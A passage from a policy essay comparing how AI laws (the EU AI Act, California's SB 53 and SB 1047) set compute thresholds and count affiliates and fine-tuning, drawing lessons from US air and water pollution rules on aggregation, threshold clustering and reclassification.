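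The most serious objection is that spending does not track danger closely either. A small company that distills a strong model, or fine-tunes a downloaded one, may spend only a few million dollars and fall far below any spending threshold. A bank that spends $1 billion a year on fraud detection could exceed the threshold without building anything dangerous, unless the rule defines AI research narrowly. Companies can also move spending to contractors or argue about which salaries count as research. Some duties also have to apply to a particular model. An evaluator checking for help with cyberattacks must test a specific system, and a company's annual accounts will not show when a new one is ready.

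The American state laws combine the two approaches, using compute to identify the model and revenue to identify the company that owes the fuller duties. But a start-up that raises $3 billion from investors and trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP would not have to publish a safety framework if it had only $30 million in sales. A spending test would cover such a company. Company-wide duties seem better for security, internal use and staff reporting, and model-based duties seem better for testing before release. Neither helps with hundreds of unrelated small developers, since each is a small company making a small model.

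### Three companies with one investor

Applying each rule to the same facts makes the differences easiest to see. Suppose Aster, Birch and Cedar are AI companies in Boston, Austin and Denver. One investment fund owns 60% of Aster, 60% of Birch and 30% of Cedar, where it appoints one of five directors. Aster employs 40 engineers who also work for the other two under contract. All three companies use one set of weights, which they keep private. They trained it in turn, each using 4 × 10^25 FLOP, for a total of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. Annual revenue is $200 million at Aster, $190 million at Birch and $150 million at Cedar.

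Under the air test, with FLOP in place of tons, all three companies are in the same line of business, but their offices are hundreds of miles apart, so they fail the adjacency condition and count as three small developers. If the regulator dropped that condition, the result would depend on control. The fund can dictate decisions at Aster and Birch, which together reach 8 × 10^25 FLOP, but it can only influence Cedar. Under EPA's 2018 reading, Cedar would therefore be left out and the total would stay below the threshold. Under the older list of factors, Cedar would probably be included because of the shared engineers and its dependence on the common weights. It would also be included under the 2018 reading if the contract let Aster's engineers decide when Cedar trains and what it releases, because Aster would then control it.

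Under the affiliate rule, Aster and Birch have a combined revenue of $390 million, which is below the $500 million line. Counting Cedar raises the total to $540 million. Revenue matters only if one of the companies is a frontier developer, and each has supplied less than half of the compute needed to qualify. The last company to train the model might have to count the earlier training, depending on how courts read the provisions on modifying an existing model. Oddly, if the fund also controls a hotel chain with $1 billion in revenue, the chain is an affiliate and puts both Aster and Birch over the revenue line. The air test would exclude the hotels because they are in a different industry. Including them is defensible for revenue, because that test partly measures who can afford to comply, but it would make no sense to count the chain's booking software toward training compute.

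In Europe, each company's 4 × 10^25 FLOP exceeds the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk, so a fair comparison needs figures ten times smaller. Each company would then supply 4 × 10^24 FLOP, for a model total of 1.2 × 10^25. If the three put the model on the market as a joint project, the model's total counts, and the coordinator or the consortium must meet the obligations. Aster is the likely coordinator because it employs the engineers. If each company instead sells its own version under its own name, the Commission would have to decide whether this is still one project or several providers modifying each other's work.

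| Rule | Companies that form one unit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Air test, current reading | None | Three developers below the threshold |
| Air test without adjacency, 2018 control test | Aster and Birch | Still below: 8 × 10^25 and 4 × 10^25 |
| Air test without adjacency, older control factors | Probably all three | Above: 1.2 × 10^26 |
| State affiliate rule | Aster and Birch, perhaps Cedar | $390 million or $540 million in revenue, but compute not added |
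| EU consortium rule (figures divided by ten) | All three, if the project is joint | One provider above the threshold |

### What could replace physical nearness

Nearness is a useful test in air law because fumes from neighboring plants mix, a shared site usually indicates a shared business, and an inspector can check the distance on a map. None of these reasons applies to AI. A developer can train one model in data centers on two continents, while two competitors can rent machines in the same building without knowing what the other is doing. A literal adjacency test would treat the developer's two sites as separate and the two competitors as one. AI rules should therefore rely on some other fact that indicates a joint undertaking and is easy to check.

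Shared weights are the closest match to a test for treating two companies as one developer. If both build on the same weights, one company's training can directly benefit the other, and a technician can often detect the relationship by comparing the parameters. But the test is far too broad for public models, since the makers of Qwen's many derivatives are mostly unconnected. A rule could count only weights that companies share privately, since private access requires somebody's permission and leaves a record of who gave it.

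Shared data is a weaker sign, because most developers train on much of the same public text. Private data, such as a jointly purchased collection of medical records, is better evidence of cooperation, but a company can license data to a competitor without any other connection. Shared funding is also weak evidence. Google develops its own Gemini models and has invested in Anthropic, one of its main competitors, so a test based on common investors could count rival companies as one developer. Regulators would learn more from whether the investor pays for a particular training run, and on what conditions.

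A regulator most wants to know whether companies make decisions together. The 2018 letter offers a workable test, which is whether one company can dictate choices that affect the other's legal duties. For AI, those choices would be when to train, how much compute to use, which safety tests to run, and whether to release. Evidence is hard to get because companies make these decisions in meetings and private messages. EPA took years to work out the relationships between a gas plant and its wells.

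The oil and gas rule suggests a way to limit that drawback, since it combines an easily checked fact with one specific link. An AI version could treat companies as one developer if they have private access to the same weights and one of them can decide how the others train or release models based on them. Aster and Birch would count as one developer if the fund's control over both counts as a shared power to decide. Whether Cedar was included would depend on its contract with Aster. The rule would miss partners who share weights and make every decision by unanimous vote. A drafter who wanted to include them could add the EU's consortium rule for joint projects, but would then have to define a project.

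## Setting the threshold and limiting clustering just below it

Whatever unit a rule counts, drafters also have to choose a threshold. If costly duties begin all at once there, everyone near the threshold has a reason to stay below it. The harm depends on how many people respond this way and on what the threshold measures. Economists have studied this response closely among American hog farmers.

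### Hog farms just below 2,500 animals

A hog produces about 1.4 gallons of manure a day. Farmers spread it on fields or store it in lagoons, and rain can wash it into rivers. In 2003 EPA tightened the Clean Water Act rules on how large livestock farms handle manure. For farms that raise hogs to market weight, the stricter rules begin at 2,500 animals.

A farmer has a financial reason to stay below that number. Chicago Policy Review's *Going Half Hog* (2012) cites a Purdue University estimate that producers would earn $17 per hog that year. With two batches a year, each place in a barn earns $34. If the stricter rules cost a farm a flat $10,200 a year (an assumed figure), a farm with 2,499 places earns $84,966, while a farm with 2,500 earns $74,800. A farm subject to the rules needs 2,799 places to earn as much as the one with 2,499. A farmer who had planned for 2,600 places would therefore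 earn more by building 2,499, but one who had planned for 4,000 would still build 4,000 and comply.

Stacy Sneeringer and Nigel Key, economists at the US Department of Agriculture, looked for this pattern in the national farm census. *Effects of Size-Based Environmental Regulations* (Sneeringer and Key, 2011) uses a regression-discontinuity design to test whether the number of farms jumps at the threshold instead of changing smoothly. In 2002 it changed smoothly, but by 2007 there was a sharp break at 2,500. Their 2012 summary, *Stricter Rules Prompt Livestock Producers To Choose Farm Size Just Below Regulatory Cutoff*, estimates that 8% of the potentially covered farms near the threshold had stayed just below it. The rate was higher among new farms, at 10.5%, probably because it is easier to plan a smaller barn than to shrink an existing one.

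Avoidance also varied by state, at around 20% in Ohio and Missouri but below 3% in Nebraska and Wisconsin. States carry out the federal rules differently, so the economists could not tell which requirement farmers were avoiding. Some of the clustering may not be avoidance, since a standard modern barn holds 1,200 hogs and two barns hold 2,400. That could inflate the estimate, but it would not easily explain the gap between Missouri and Nebraska.

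The effect on rivers was worse than an avoidance rate of 8% would suggest. Chen, Lade and colleagues (2025), in *Size-based regulation and water quality*, matched records of hog farms in Iowa, which raises about a third of the country's hogs, with readings from pollution monitors downstream. Ammonia fell by 6% to 8% downstream of the large farms, while phosphorus and dissolved oxygen improved little or not at all. Pollution rose downstream of mid-sized farms, which the new rules exempted. The number of mid-sized farms also grew, and the overall effect on water quality was statistically indistinguishable from zero. In Ohio State University's *Study Uncovers the Impact of Clean Water Act Regulations on Water Quality* (2025), Chen says that the rules encouraged many smaller operations to enter the industry below the cutoff. Some of them might have entered anyway, but a regulator who counts only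 the farms clustered just under the cutoff will miss growth in the rest of the exempt group.

### When staying small is evasion

A farmer who keeps 2,400 hogs instead of 2,600 produces about 8% less manure and breaks no law. Two brothers who replace a planned farm of 4,800 with two farms of 2,400 produce the same amount of manure, but neither has to follow the stricter rules. (If one of them really runs both farms, the problem is splitting, which calls for a different remedy.) Regulators can judge whether a threshold is working better by checking whether the harm fell along with the number the rule measures than by asking whether anyone meant to avoid the rule.

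In air pollution law, a plant that gets below the threshold usually does less harm, because the threshold is in tons of the pollutant itself. A plant that gets below 10 tons of benzene by emitting less benzene has done what Congress wanted, even if its only motive was to avoid paperwork. Compute is less closely tied to harm. A developer might plan a run of 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, then find that cleaner training data gives the same result with 9 × 10^25, which is below the American threshold of 10^26. The developer has acted honestly and efficiently, but the model is as capable as the one that would have been covered. Another developer might drop a larger model because the duties would cost too much. That lowers the risk, but users lose whatever the larger model would have done for them.

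### Plants that accept a limit

In air law, a synthetic minor source is a plant that could emit more than the major-source threshold but accepts enforceable limits that keep it below, such as a print shop that agrees to run only one shift. EPA's *Review of Final Rule Reclassification of Major Sources as Area Sources* (2024) lists limits on hours, pollution controls and limits on materials as options, provided that they are enforceable. The plant gives up some capacity, and inspectors can check that it is keeping to the limits.

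How well this works depends on how the permit is written. An inspector can't easily check a limit of "9 tons of toluene a year" but can check a limit on gallons of ink against monthly purchase records. EPA Office of Inspector General (2021) reviewed 16 synthetic minor permits for natural gas operations in Colorado and Oklahoma and found that 102 of their 529 limits, about one in five, lacked sufficient information. EPA had issued guidance on writing such limits but did not review the permits to see whether states followed it. These few permits from one industry can't represent the whole country, but they show that a plant can be classified as small without anyone being able to confirm that its emissions are low.

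EPA puts synthetic minors whose limits are above 80% of the threshold in a separate category, SM-80, as the lawyer James Smith explains in *EPA's Inspector General Criticizes Agency Oversight of California and Texas Air Compliance Programs*. For a 10-ton threshold, these are plants with limits between 8 and 10 tons. They deserve more inspections because a small breach would make them major sources. But in a second audit, the EPA Office of Inspector General (2024) found that EPA had not made sure that two of the largest air agencies, in Texas and the Los Angeles region, identified and inspected these plants.

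### Once in, always in

A major source of hazardous air pollutants must meet standards based on the best-controlled plants in its industry. The equipment a plant installs to comply often brings its emissions far below the 10- and 25-ton thresholds, and EPA then has to decide whether the plant still counts as major.

Both answers have drawbacks. A furniture plant that emits 40 tons of toluene a year can cut that to 2 tons by installing equipment that removes 95% of it. If the plant can then become a minor source by accepting a limit of 9.9 tons, it can run the equipment less and emit almost five times as much. But if major status is permanent, a plant that emits 11 tons has less reason to switch to a water-based finish that would cut its emissions to 6 tons, because it would keep all the duties of a major source.

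Under a 1995 EPA guidance memo that became known as "once in, always in", a plant that was a major source when its first strict standard took effect stayed one permanently. According to Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Once In Always In Guidance for Major Sources*, EPA proposed a replacement in 2007 but never finished it, withdrew the memo in January 2018, and in 2020 issued a rule that lets a major source reclassify at any time once it limits its emissions. The agency argued that the Clean Air Act defines a major source by what it emits or could emit and sets no deadline for getting below the threshold.

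EPA's *Reclassification of Major Sources as Area Sources Under Section 112* (2020) estimated the rule's effect. "Area source" is the legal name for a minor source of these pollutants. Of 7,183 major sources, about a third already emitted less than 75% of the threshold. If all of those reclassified, they would save $90.6 million a year after the first year. About 130 plants in seven industries might increase their emissions by a total of 900 to 1,260 tons a year, or roughly 7 to 10 tons each. EPA stressed that this was an illustration rather than a forecast, and under another set of assumptions the rule cut emissions by 180 tons.

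EPA also examined the permits of 69 plants that had reclassified since 2018 and found that nearly all had kept the controls or practices they used as major sources. This is the best evidence for the rule, but permits record requirements rather than actual emissions. Early applicants may also have been the plants that could most easily keep their emissions low. Opponents expected a much larger effect. In Earthjustice's *EPA Narrows Loophole That Allows Mega-Polluters to Dodge Control Requirements*, Jane Williams of California Communities Against Toxics said that more than half of all major sources would have escaped their duty to cut toxic pollution.

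In September 2024 EPA again required plants covered by certain strict standards for seven pollutants to keep meeting those standards even after reclassifying. These pollutants, which include mercury and dioxins, persist in the environment and build up in living things. EPA relied on a provision of the Act that requires it to keep sources of at least 90% of the emissions of each of the seven under strict standards. The Act contains no such requirement for other hazardous pollutants, so that argument does not apply to them.

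Congress repealed the restriction the next year. The Office of Senator John Curtis, the Utah Republican who sponsored the repeal, argued that the rule discouraged companies from investing in cleaner equipment because they would face the same duties afterwards. The Senate passed the repeal 52 to 46 and the House 216 to 212, and President Trump signed it on June 20, 2025. Congress used the Congressional Review Act, which bars an agency from issuing a substantially similar rule without new legislation. EPA restored the 2020 text on January 2, 2026, in a rule published in the Federal Register (2026), and estimated the savings at $65.5 million a year.

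Environmental groups and a coalition of states sued over the 2020 rule in January 2021. The environmental groups' case is still undecided, according to Harvard's tracker, which was last updated in February 2026. The appeals court has separated the dispute over the definition of potential to emit and put it on hold. It has also paused a newer suit in which the Sierra Club argues that the repeal reopened the question of whether EPA meets the 90% requirement. Environmental groups dropped their challenge to the 2024 rule in February 2026 because that rule no longer exists.

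An AI law must also settle what happens to a company that trains one model above the threshold and then only smaller ones. California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who "has trained" or started training a frontier model. Read literally, that status is permanent. The law's heavier duties depend on the previous year's revenue, so a company can stop being subject to them. Permanent status is easier to defend for AI developers than for factories. Once a factory cuts its emissions, it stops adding that pollution, but a model released three years ago can still be in use after its developer has turned to smaller projects. It would be reasonable to keep the duties that concern the old model for as long as the developer offers it, and to let the others lapse.

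### Greenhouse gases and a number set too low

A threshold can also be set far too low, as the Clean Air Act's permit thresholds of 100 or 250 tons a year were for carbon dioxide. When greenhouse gases became subject to the permit programs, EPA's *Prevention of Significant Deterioration and Title V Greenhouse Gas Tailoring Rule* (2010) raised the thresholds for them. In most cases a source would newly need a permit only if it could emit 100,000 tons a year.

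Figures from EPA (2015) show what the change was meant to achieve. The earlier figure of 6.1 million operating permits comes from the Supreme Court's opinion.

| | At the Act's thresholds | Under the Tailoring Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Sources needing operating permits | About 6.1 million | 15,550 |
| Construction permit actions a year that address greenhouse gases | 82,000 | 1,600 |
| Share of emissions from stationary sources covered | 78% | 67% |
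| Yearly cost to permitting authorities | $21 billion | $69 million |

The higher threshold reduced coverage by 11 percentage points and saved permitting authorities almost $21 billion a year. The first 67 points of coverage cost them about $1 million per point, while the next 11 would have cost about $1.9 billion per point.

The Tailoring Rule made practical sense, but EPA had no power to write it. In *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA*, the Supreme Court held that an agency cannot replace numbers that Congress put in a statute with its own. It also held that greenhouse gases alone could not make a source subject to the permit programs, which Congress designed for what the Environmental Law Reporter (2014) summary of the case calls a "relative handful of large sources". EPA could still impose greenhouse gas controls on plants that already needed a permit for other pollutants.

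The case is a warning to AI lawmakers about where they put the threshold. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission change its 10^25 threshold by a delegated act, which is secondary legislation that the European Parliament and member states can block. The American state laws put the number in the statute itself. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and recommend changes, but the legislature has to pass them.

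A low threshold would also cover a great many AI developers. Under the Commission's assumptions about chips, a run of 10^23 FLOP takes 26 Nvidia H100s for three months. At an assumed rent of $2.50 per chip per hour, the run would cost about $140,000, which a university department or a small start-up can afford. The EU applies only its lighter duties at that level.

### Compute as a first filter

*Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2024 paper by Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, makes a careful case for basing thresholds on compute. It adds to the advantages already described that outsiders such as cloud providers can check the figure. Heim and Koessler propose compute as an initial filter, since they do not think it can establish how dangerous a model is. Crossing the threshold should trigger a notification and tests, and the safeguards required of the developer should depend on the test results.

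Sara Hooker, then head of research at the AI company Cohere's nonprofit lab, was more critical the same year in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing too quickly for a fixed threshold. Better data, distillation and improved training methods let small models beat much larger ones, and researchers have often failed to predict which abilities appear at which scale. Hooker recommends thresholds that move with the field and an index that combines compute with other measures of risk. Ball and Ramakrishnan's doubts about compute, described earlier, support this view. For example, a developer can get better answers from a finished model, without changing its parameters, by giving it more computing time for each question.

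Much of this disagreement is about what happens after a model crosses the threshold. If crossing it led to a ban or an expensive license, covering a harmless model would be a serious error, and Hooker's doubts would be close to decisive. If crossing it leads to a form and a set of tests, the developer of a harmless model loses some weeks of work. Heim and Koessler's design therefore deals well with harmless models above the threshold, but it does much less about dangerous models below it, because they never reach the tests.

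Microsoft's phi-4 illustrates the second problem. It has about 15 billion parameters, and Microsoft reports training it on 9.8 trillion tokens. The Commission's shortcut therefore gives roughly 9 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Yet phi-4 outscored GPT-4o on difficult science questions. One test does not show that the two models were equally capable, but a regulator who used compute alone to decide which models to test on science would have skipped phi-4.

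The critics have more trouble proposing a better first filter. No agency can test every model on Hugging Face. Users, revenue and spending are also easy to count, but they are weaker indicators of what a model can do, and users and revenue only exist after release. Compute seems worth keeping as the first filter, provided that regulators have another way to find dangerous models below the threshold.

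### How quickly 10^26 goes out of date

Improvements in training methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, a 2024 paper by researchers at Epoch AI and their colleagues, estimated that this compute had halved about every eight months since 2012, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 14 months. The central estimate is close to a threefold fall each year. At a threefold annual fall, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years.

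| Compute needed to match a 10^26 FLOP model | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving every 14 months | 5.5 × 10^25 | 3.0 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| Threefold fall each year | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| Halving every 5 months | 1.9 × 10^25 | 3.6 × 10^24 | 6.8 × 10^23 |

President Biden set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP in an October 2023 executive order. President Trump has since revoked the order, but the states adopted the threshold. Based on the middle row, a developer could match a 10^26 FLOP model from that time three years later with about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is also well below the EU's threshold. At $2.50 per H100-hour, the original run costs about $140 million, and the 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP run needed to match it after two years costs about $16 million. After four years, matching it would cost under $2 million, even if chips do not get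 any cheaper.

The estimate is based on how well models predict text, using data that end in 2023, so it leaves out much of what developers have since gained by training models on worked problems and letting them reason at length. Progress on practical tasks may have been faster. Progress may also slow, so a trend from the 2010s may not hold through 2030.

At the same time, the largest training runs keep growing, which is why Epoch AI projects more than 200 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030. The two trends require opposite corrections. A regulator that wants to keep covering a particular ability, such as skill at writing cyberattacks, has to lower the threshold every year, while one that wants to cover only the few most advanced models has to raise it. The second aim is more manageable and fits the case for watching new abilities where they first appear. However, it lets older abilities spread,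 which matters most when there is no good defense against them. A legislature should decide which aim it has before it tells an agency to "update" the threshold.

### Ways to move or soften the line

Updating the threshold periodically corrects for drift but doesn't reduce clustering, because developers can gather just below the new number. Updating also requires a forecast, and the slow and fast estimates in the table differ by a factor of about eight after two years. A fixed formula that divided the threshold by three each year could therefore be far off within a few years. Yearly review by an agency with the power to change the number is safer, as long as changes apply only to runs that start some months later, because developers book their chips well in advance.

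Tiers reduce clustering by making each step smaller. In the hog example, replacing the flat $10,200 with a charge that rises evenly between 2,000 and 3,000 places would cost $10.20 for each extra place, which still earns $34. No farm would then make more money by stopping at 2,499. AI rules could do something similar by requiring a notification at 10^25 FLOP, standard tests at 3 × 10^25 and an outside audit at 10^26. The 2023 executive order had a separate tier of this kind for models trained mainly on biological data, starting at 10^23. But many duties do not divide neatly. A company either has a secure place to store its model's parameters or it does not, so some steps will stay steep. (Whether very small developers should have any duties at all is a separate matter.)

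Capability tests try to measure what the law is meant to control, and a developer cannot stay below a capability threshold just by using compute more efficiently. But developers can still cluster below it. If strict duties begin when a model solves 50% of a set of hacking problems, a developer has a reason to stop at 48%, or to test the model without the tools that would help it most. Tests also become outdated as models improve, and thieves may steal a model before anyone has tested it. Capability tests work best as Heim and Koessler propose, after a cheaper filter has picked out the models worth testing.

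Another remedy is to designate particular models below the line, as the EU's AI Act allows, which gives developers less reason to stop at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. Its criteria include the model's size, training data, test results and number of users, and it presumes a large market impact when a model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months.

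Designation creates uncertainty for honest firms and work for the regulator, who has to build a case for each model. A case as long as EPA's dispute with Summit Petroleum would outlast most AI models. The regulator must also learn that the model exists, although the strict rules did not require its developer to report it. Designation suits a few conspicuous models, perhaps a dozen a year, but would fail as the main way of covering thousands.

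Counting planned compute is the closest match to the pollution rule's "potential to emit". The EU already expects an estimate before the main training run, and California's definition covers a developer who has started training and "intends to use" enough compute. Without such a rule, a company could train for months before its duties began at 10^26 FLOP, then release the model soon after. A strict copy of the pollution rule would count the compute a developer's hardware could perform. A cluster of 26,000 H100s can perform 10^26 FLOP in three months and about 4 × 10^26 in a year, so its owner would be covered even if it used the cluster only for weather forecasting. Planned compute is therefore a better measure than capacity, though it is easier to misstate.

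A developer who wants to stay below the threshold could accept an enforceable cap, as a synthetic minor does. A company planning a run of 8.5 × 10^25 FLOP would agree to stop there, and its cloud provider would keep records of chip-hours that a regulator could inspect. The agreement could be modeled on the Colorado and Oklahoma permits and specify which chips count, how the parties convert hours into FLOP, and who reports when the total nears the cap. Regulators could also adapt the SM-80 category by requiring extra checks for any run planned at between 80% and 100% of the threshold. Since the Commission accepts estimates that are off by 30%, that band should probably start lower, at around 70%.

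## Counting fine-tuning and repeated modification

Even if a developer keeps an agreement to stop a training run at 8.5 × 10^25 FLOP, the model may pass the threshold later if the developer, or someone who downloads the model, trains it further. A drafter therefore has to decide when to count later training together with the original run. The Clean Air Act's permit program for enlarged plants raises the same question, because companies often expand a plant through a series of projects.

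### When several small projects count as one

New Source Review is a U.S. program that requires companies to get a permit before building a large source of air pollution or making a major change to one. In an area with clean air, the applicant must install the best available pollution controls, show that the project will not push pollution above national limits, and go through a public hearing. Regulators decide in two steps whether a change is major. They first ask whether the project alone would raise emissions of a pollutant by a "significant" amount, which is 40 tons a year for sulfur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and volatile organic compounds (vapors from solvents, paints and fuels). If it would, they add in the plant's other increases and decreases over about five years, and require a permit only if the net increase is also significant.

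A project that stays under 40 tons never reaches the second step. A company planning a coating line that emits 70 tons of solvent vapor could therefore describe it as two lines of 35 tons and avoid the permit, unless the regulator treats the two lines as one project, which EPA calls project aggregation.

The best-known case is 3M's research center in Maplewood, Minnesota. In *Applicability of New Source Review Circumvention Guidance to 3M*, a 1993 memo, John Rasnic of EPA's compliance division reported that the center had received 12 minor permits in 18 months. Four of them, issued within about six months, together allowed 119.2 more tons a year of volatile organic compounds, three times the significant amount. They also allowed 39.8 tons of sulfur dioxide and 39.4 tons of nitrogen dioxide. 3M replied that independent divisions had funded the projects and that each made sense alone, and Minnesota's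 pollution agency agreed.

Rasnic did not accept this as a complete answer. The law treats the center as one source, and a research center can expect to start some new projects every year, so "3M should not benefit from the absence of a plant-wide production plan." The memo lists several kinds of evidence that small projects belong together:

- The company files several minor applications within a short time.
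- It finances the projects as one, or one project could not pay its way for a year without the others.
- Its forecasts to investors assume more production than the permits allow.
- Its representatives have described plans that do not match the permits.
- EPA's own analysis suggests that a sensible management would have planned the projects together.

Some of this is evidence of intent, which raises its own problems. But Rasnic also proposed adding up the increases in each of the plant's planning periods, a method that does not depend on intent. Another option was a cap on the whole plant's emissions, which 3M could raise only by going through the full review. EPA and Minnesota had recently worked out a permit like this for a 3M plant in St. Paul.

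The memo concedes that EPA cannot require plants to aggregate all small increases. A plant that adds 35 tons every few years through truly unrelated projects can add 350 tons in ten steps without needing the major permit, although each step may need a lighter state permit.

### The "substantially related" test

EPA replaced its collection of letters and memos with a general test in 2009. EPA's *Prevention of Significant Deterioration (PSD) and Nonattainment New Source Review (NNSR)* (2018) explains that projects count as one if they are "substantially related", meaning they have a strong technical or economic connection. Signs of this are that one project loses much of its benefit without the other, or that the company planned both in the same engineering study, carried them out close together in time, or used connected equipment. If a paper mill adds a boiler that emits 30 tons a year and,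 a year later, a dryer that emits 25 tons and runs on the boiler's steam, the two count as one project of 55 tons. If the second project had been a paint booth in the warehouse, they would count as two projects, and neither would be significant.

EPA also presumes that projects three or more years apart are not substantially related. By then a company is usually in a new budget and construction cycle, and a long gap makes it less likely that the company deliberately split a larger project. A regulator can rebut the presumption, for example with evidence that the company planned an expansion in phases from the start. EPA does not presume that projects less than three years apart are related. It also dropped a passage in the 3M memo that linked projects through the plant's "overall basic purpose", because almost any investment serves that purpose.

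The test took nearly ten years to come into force. Two weeks after EPA published it, the Natural Resources Defense Council asked the agency to reconsider. EPA suspended the test and proposed in 2010 to revoke it. The group argued that the Clean Air Act covers "any physical change" that increases emissions, and that the test could leave out a set of changes that people would ordinarily call one change. In November 2018 EPA rejected the argument, reasoning that a common meaning of "a single change" does not include several unrelated changes, and put the 2009 test into effect unchanged. States that run their own approved programs may still define a project differently.

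EPA's *Project Aggregation*, an index of the agency's guidance, still lists seven documents from 1983 to 2018, including a 2005 review of "splitting of projects" at the wire maker Southwire. EPA decided against a fixed numerical cutoff because one that works at one plant may be unreasonable at another. The drawback, as with Summit Petroleum's wells, is that case-by-case judgments take time.

### Offsetting increases with decreases

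A company can also get below 40 tons by combining an increase with an unrelated decrease. In 2018 EPA began letting companies count decreases as well as increases in the first step, as long as they belong to the same project. The agency calls this project emissions accounting and made it a rule in 2020. Environmental groups sued, and on July 28, 2026 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the rule in *Environmental Defense Fund v. Environmental Protection Agency* (FindLaw).

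The court illustrated the danger with a plant that makes three changes. The first adds 30 tons of emissions a year, the second adds 60, and the third removes 25. If regulators consider each change separately, the 60-ton increase is significant and goes to the second step. If the company combines the second and third changes into one project, that project adds only 35 tons, and both it and the 30-ton change are too small to reach the second step, even though the plant's emissions rise by 65 tons a year.

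The groups argued that nothing prevents this because the "substantially related" test is only EPA's interpretation and does not bind anyone. The court disagreed and called the test "far from toothless". Companies still have to follow the binding definitions of a modification and a project and face enforcement if they stretch them, and a court could find EPA arbitrary if it ignored its own interpretation. EPA had considered a binding version and withdrew it in July 2025, partly because it had not seen companies combining too much or too little in past permits. The court accepted that explanation, but the absence of such cases is fairly weak evidence. The court also acknowledged that some projects escape the program's recordkeeping, and bundled projects without records would be hard to find.

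The court left open whether a plant can avoid this permit by counting reductions that will come later. It said this may be unlawful in particular cases, but the groups had challenged only the rule as a whole. The Tennessee Valley Authority has been building two gas turbines at the Cumberland coal plant without the permit by counting such reductions, so for a time the old and new units can all run.

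The EU's AI rules do not allow this kind of offsetting. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a provider cannot escape the systemic-risk category by pointing to safeguards it has added or plans to add. Training that removes dangerous knowledge adds to a model's compute total, because it changes the parameters. Disallowing offsets seems right for open-weight models, because a later user can undo a safeguard much more easily than a factory can undo the closure of a boiler.

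### What the AI laws count

In Europe, the treatment of later training depends on who does it. Further training by the provider, or by a contractor on its behalf, counts as part of the same model. The provider must track compute throughout the model's life, since later training can trigger the duty to notify the European Commission. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's online service, it can be unclear who did the training, because the developer keeps the parameters and the Commission regards control over them as an important factor.

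A downstream modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines' indicator of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. The threshold is relative because training a larger model on the same data takes more compute. The Commission's shortcut approximates compute as six times parameters times tokens, so anyone who trains the whole model passes the threshold by using more than a third as many tokens as the original developer. The legal software company described earlier started with a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, so it would need more than 5 trillion tokens of court decisions. It used 10 billion, or 1/500 of that. The Commission expects that few modifications currently pass the threshold.

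If a modifier does not know how much compute went into the original model and cannot estimate it, the guidelines replace that amount with the relevant legal threshold. The cutoff is then a third of 10^25, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, if the original is a systemic-risk model, and a third of 10^23, or 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, otherwise. These fallback cutoffs are usually much stricter than the normal rule. For a base model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, the normal cutoff is 3 × 10^24, about 90 times the fallback. A modifier therefore has good reason to ask for the original model's compute figure or estimate it.

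A modifier that becomes a provider need only document its own changes, apply a copyright policy to the data it added and publish a summary of that data. The duties are much heavier if the base model was already in the systemic-risk category. The modified model is then presumed to be in that category too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the evaluation and security duties.

California's SB 53, like the New York and Illinois laws, adds the compute a developer uses for later modifications to that of the original run. If a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and later adds 2 × 10^25, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, which is above the 10^26 threshold, so the law applies. The law is less clear when different companies carry out the two stages. On a broad reading, anyone who even briefly fine-tunes a 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP model has a frontier model, because the original run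 counts no matter who did it. On a narrow reading, only the developer's own compute counts. The narrow reading seems better, since the definition of a frontier developer requires the person to have used, or intend to use, that much computing power. But it lets a chain of companies pass the threshold together without any of them being covered.

SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, directly addressed the modification of other people's models. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes two ways a model could have been covered. Its developer could have trained it with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, or someone could have created it by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. A lightly fine-tuned copy would have been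 a "covered model derivative" instead. The fine-tuning threshold was 30% of the compute used to train the smallest covered model but only 3% of that used for a model trained with 10^27 operations, so over time it would have covered more modifiers of the largest models. The bill also appeared to ignore fine-tuning of a model that had not reached 10^26 operations, however much compute the fine-tuning used.

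| Rule | What the regulator counts | When a modifier takes on duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU, training by the original provider | Everything from the main training run onward | Strictest duties when the total passes 10^25 FLOP |
| EU, training by another company | That company's modification, compared with the original | Above one third of the original's compute; if unknown, 3.3 × 10^24 or 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP |
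| California SB 53 | The original run and the developer's later modifications | When the total passes 10^26; unclear if another company did the original run |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Fine-tuning of a model that is already covered | At 3 × 10^25 operations and a cost above $10 million |

A relative threshold has the opposite drawback from SB 1047's fixed one, as it can miss large amounts of training on large models. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, a third is 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, more than three times the amount at which the EU presumes systemic risk. A company could do up to that much training on another company's model without exceeding the indicator.

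### Whether the base model's compute is added

Section 3.2.2 of the EU guidelines, on modifiers and systemic risk, covers only base models already in the systemic-risk category, and it does not add the base model's compute to the modifier's. Hacker and Holweg explain in *The regulation of fine-tuning* that under the Commission's consultation draft, a modifier would also have become a provider if the original model and the modification together crossed 10^25 FLOP for the first time. They supported this provision because it stops companies from dividing a model's development among several parties, but the final text omits it.

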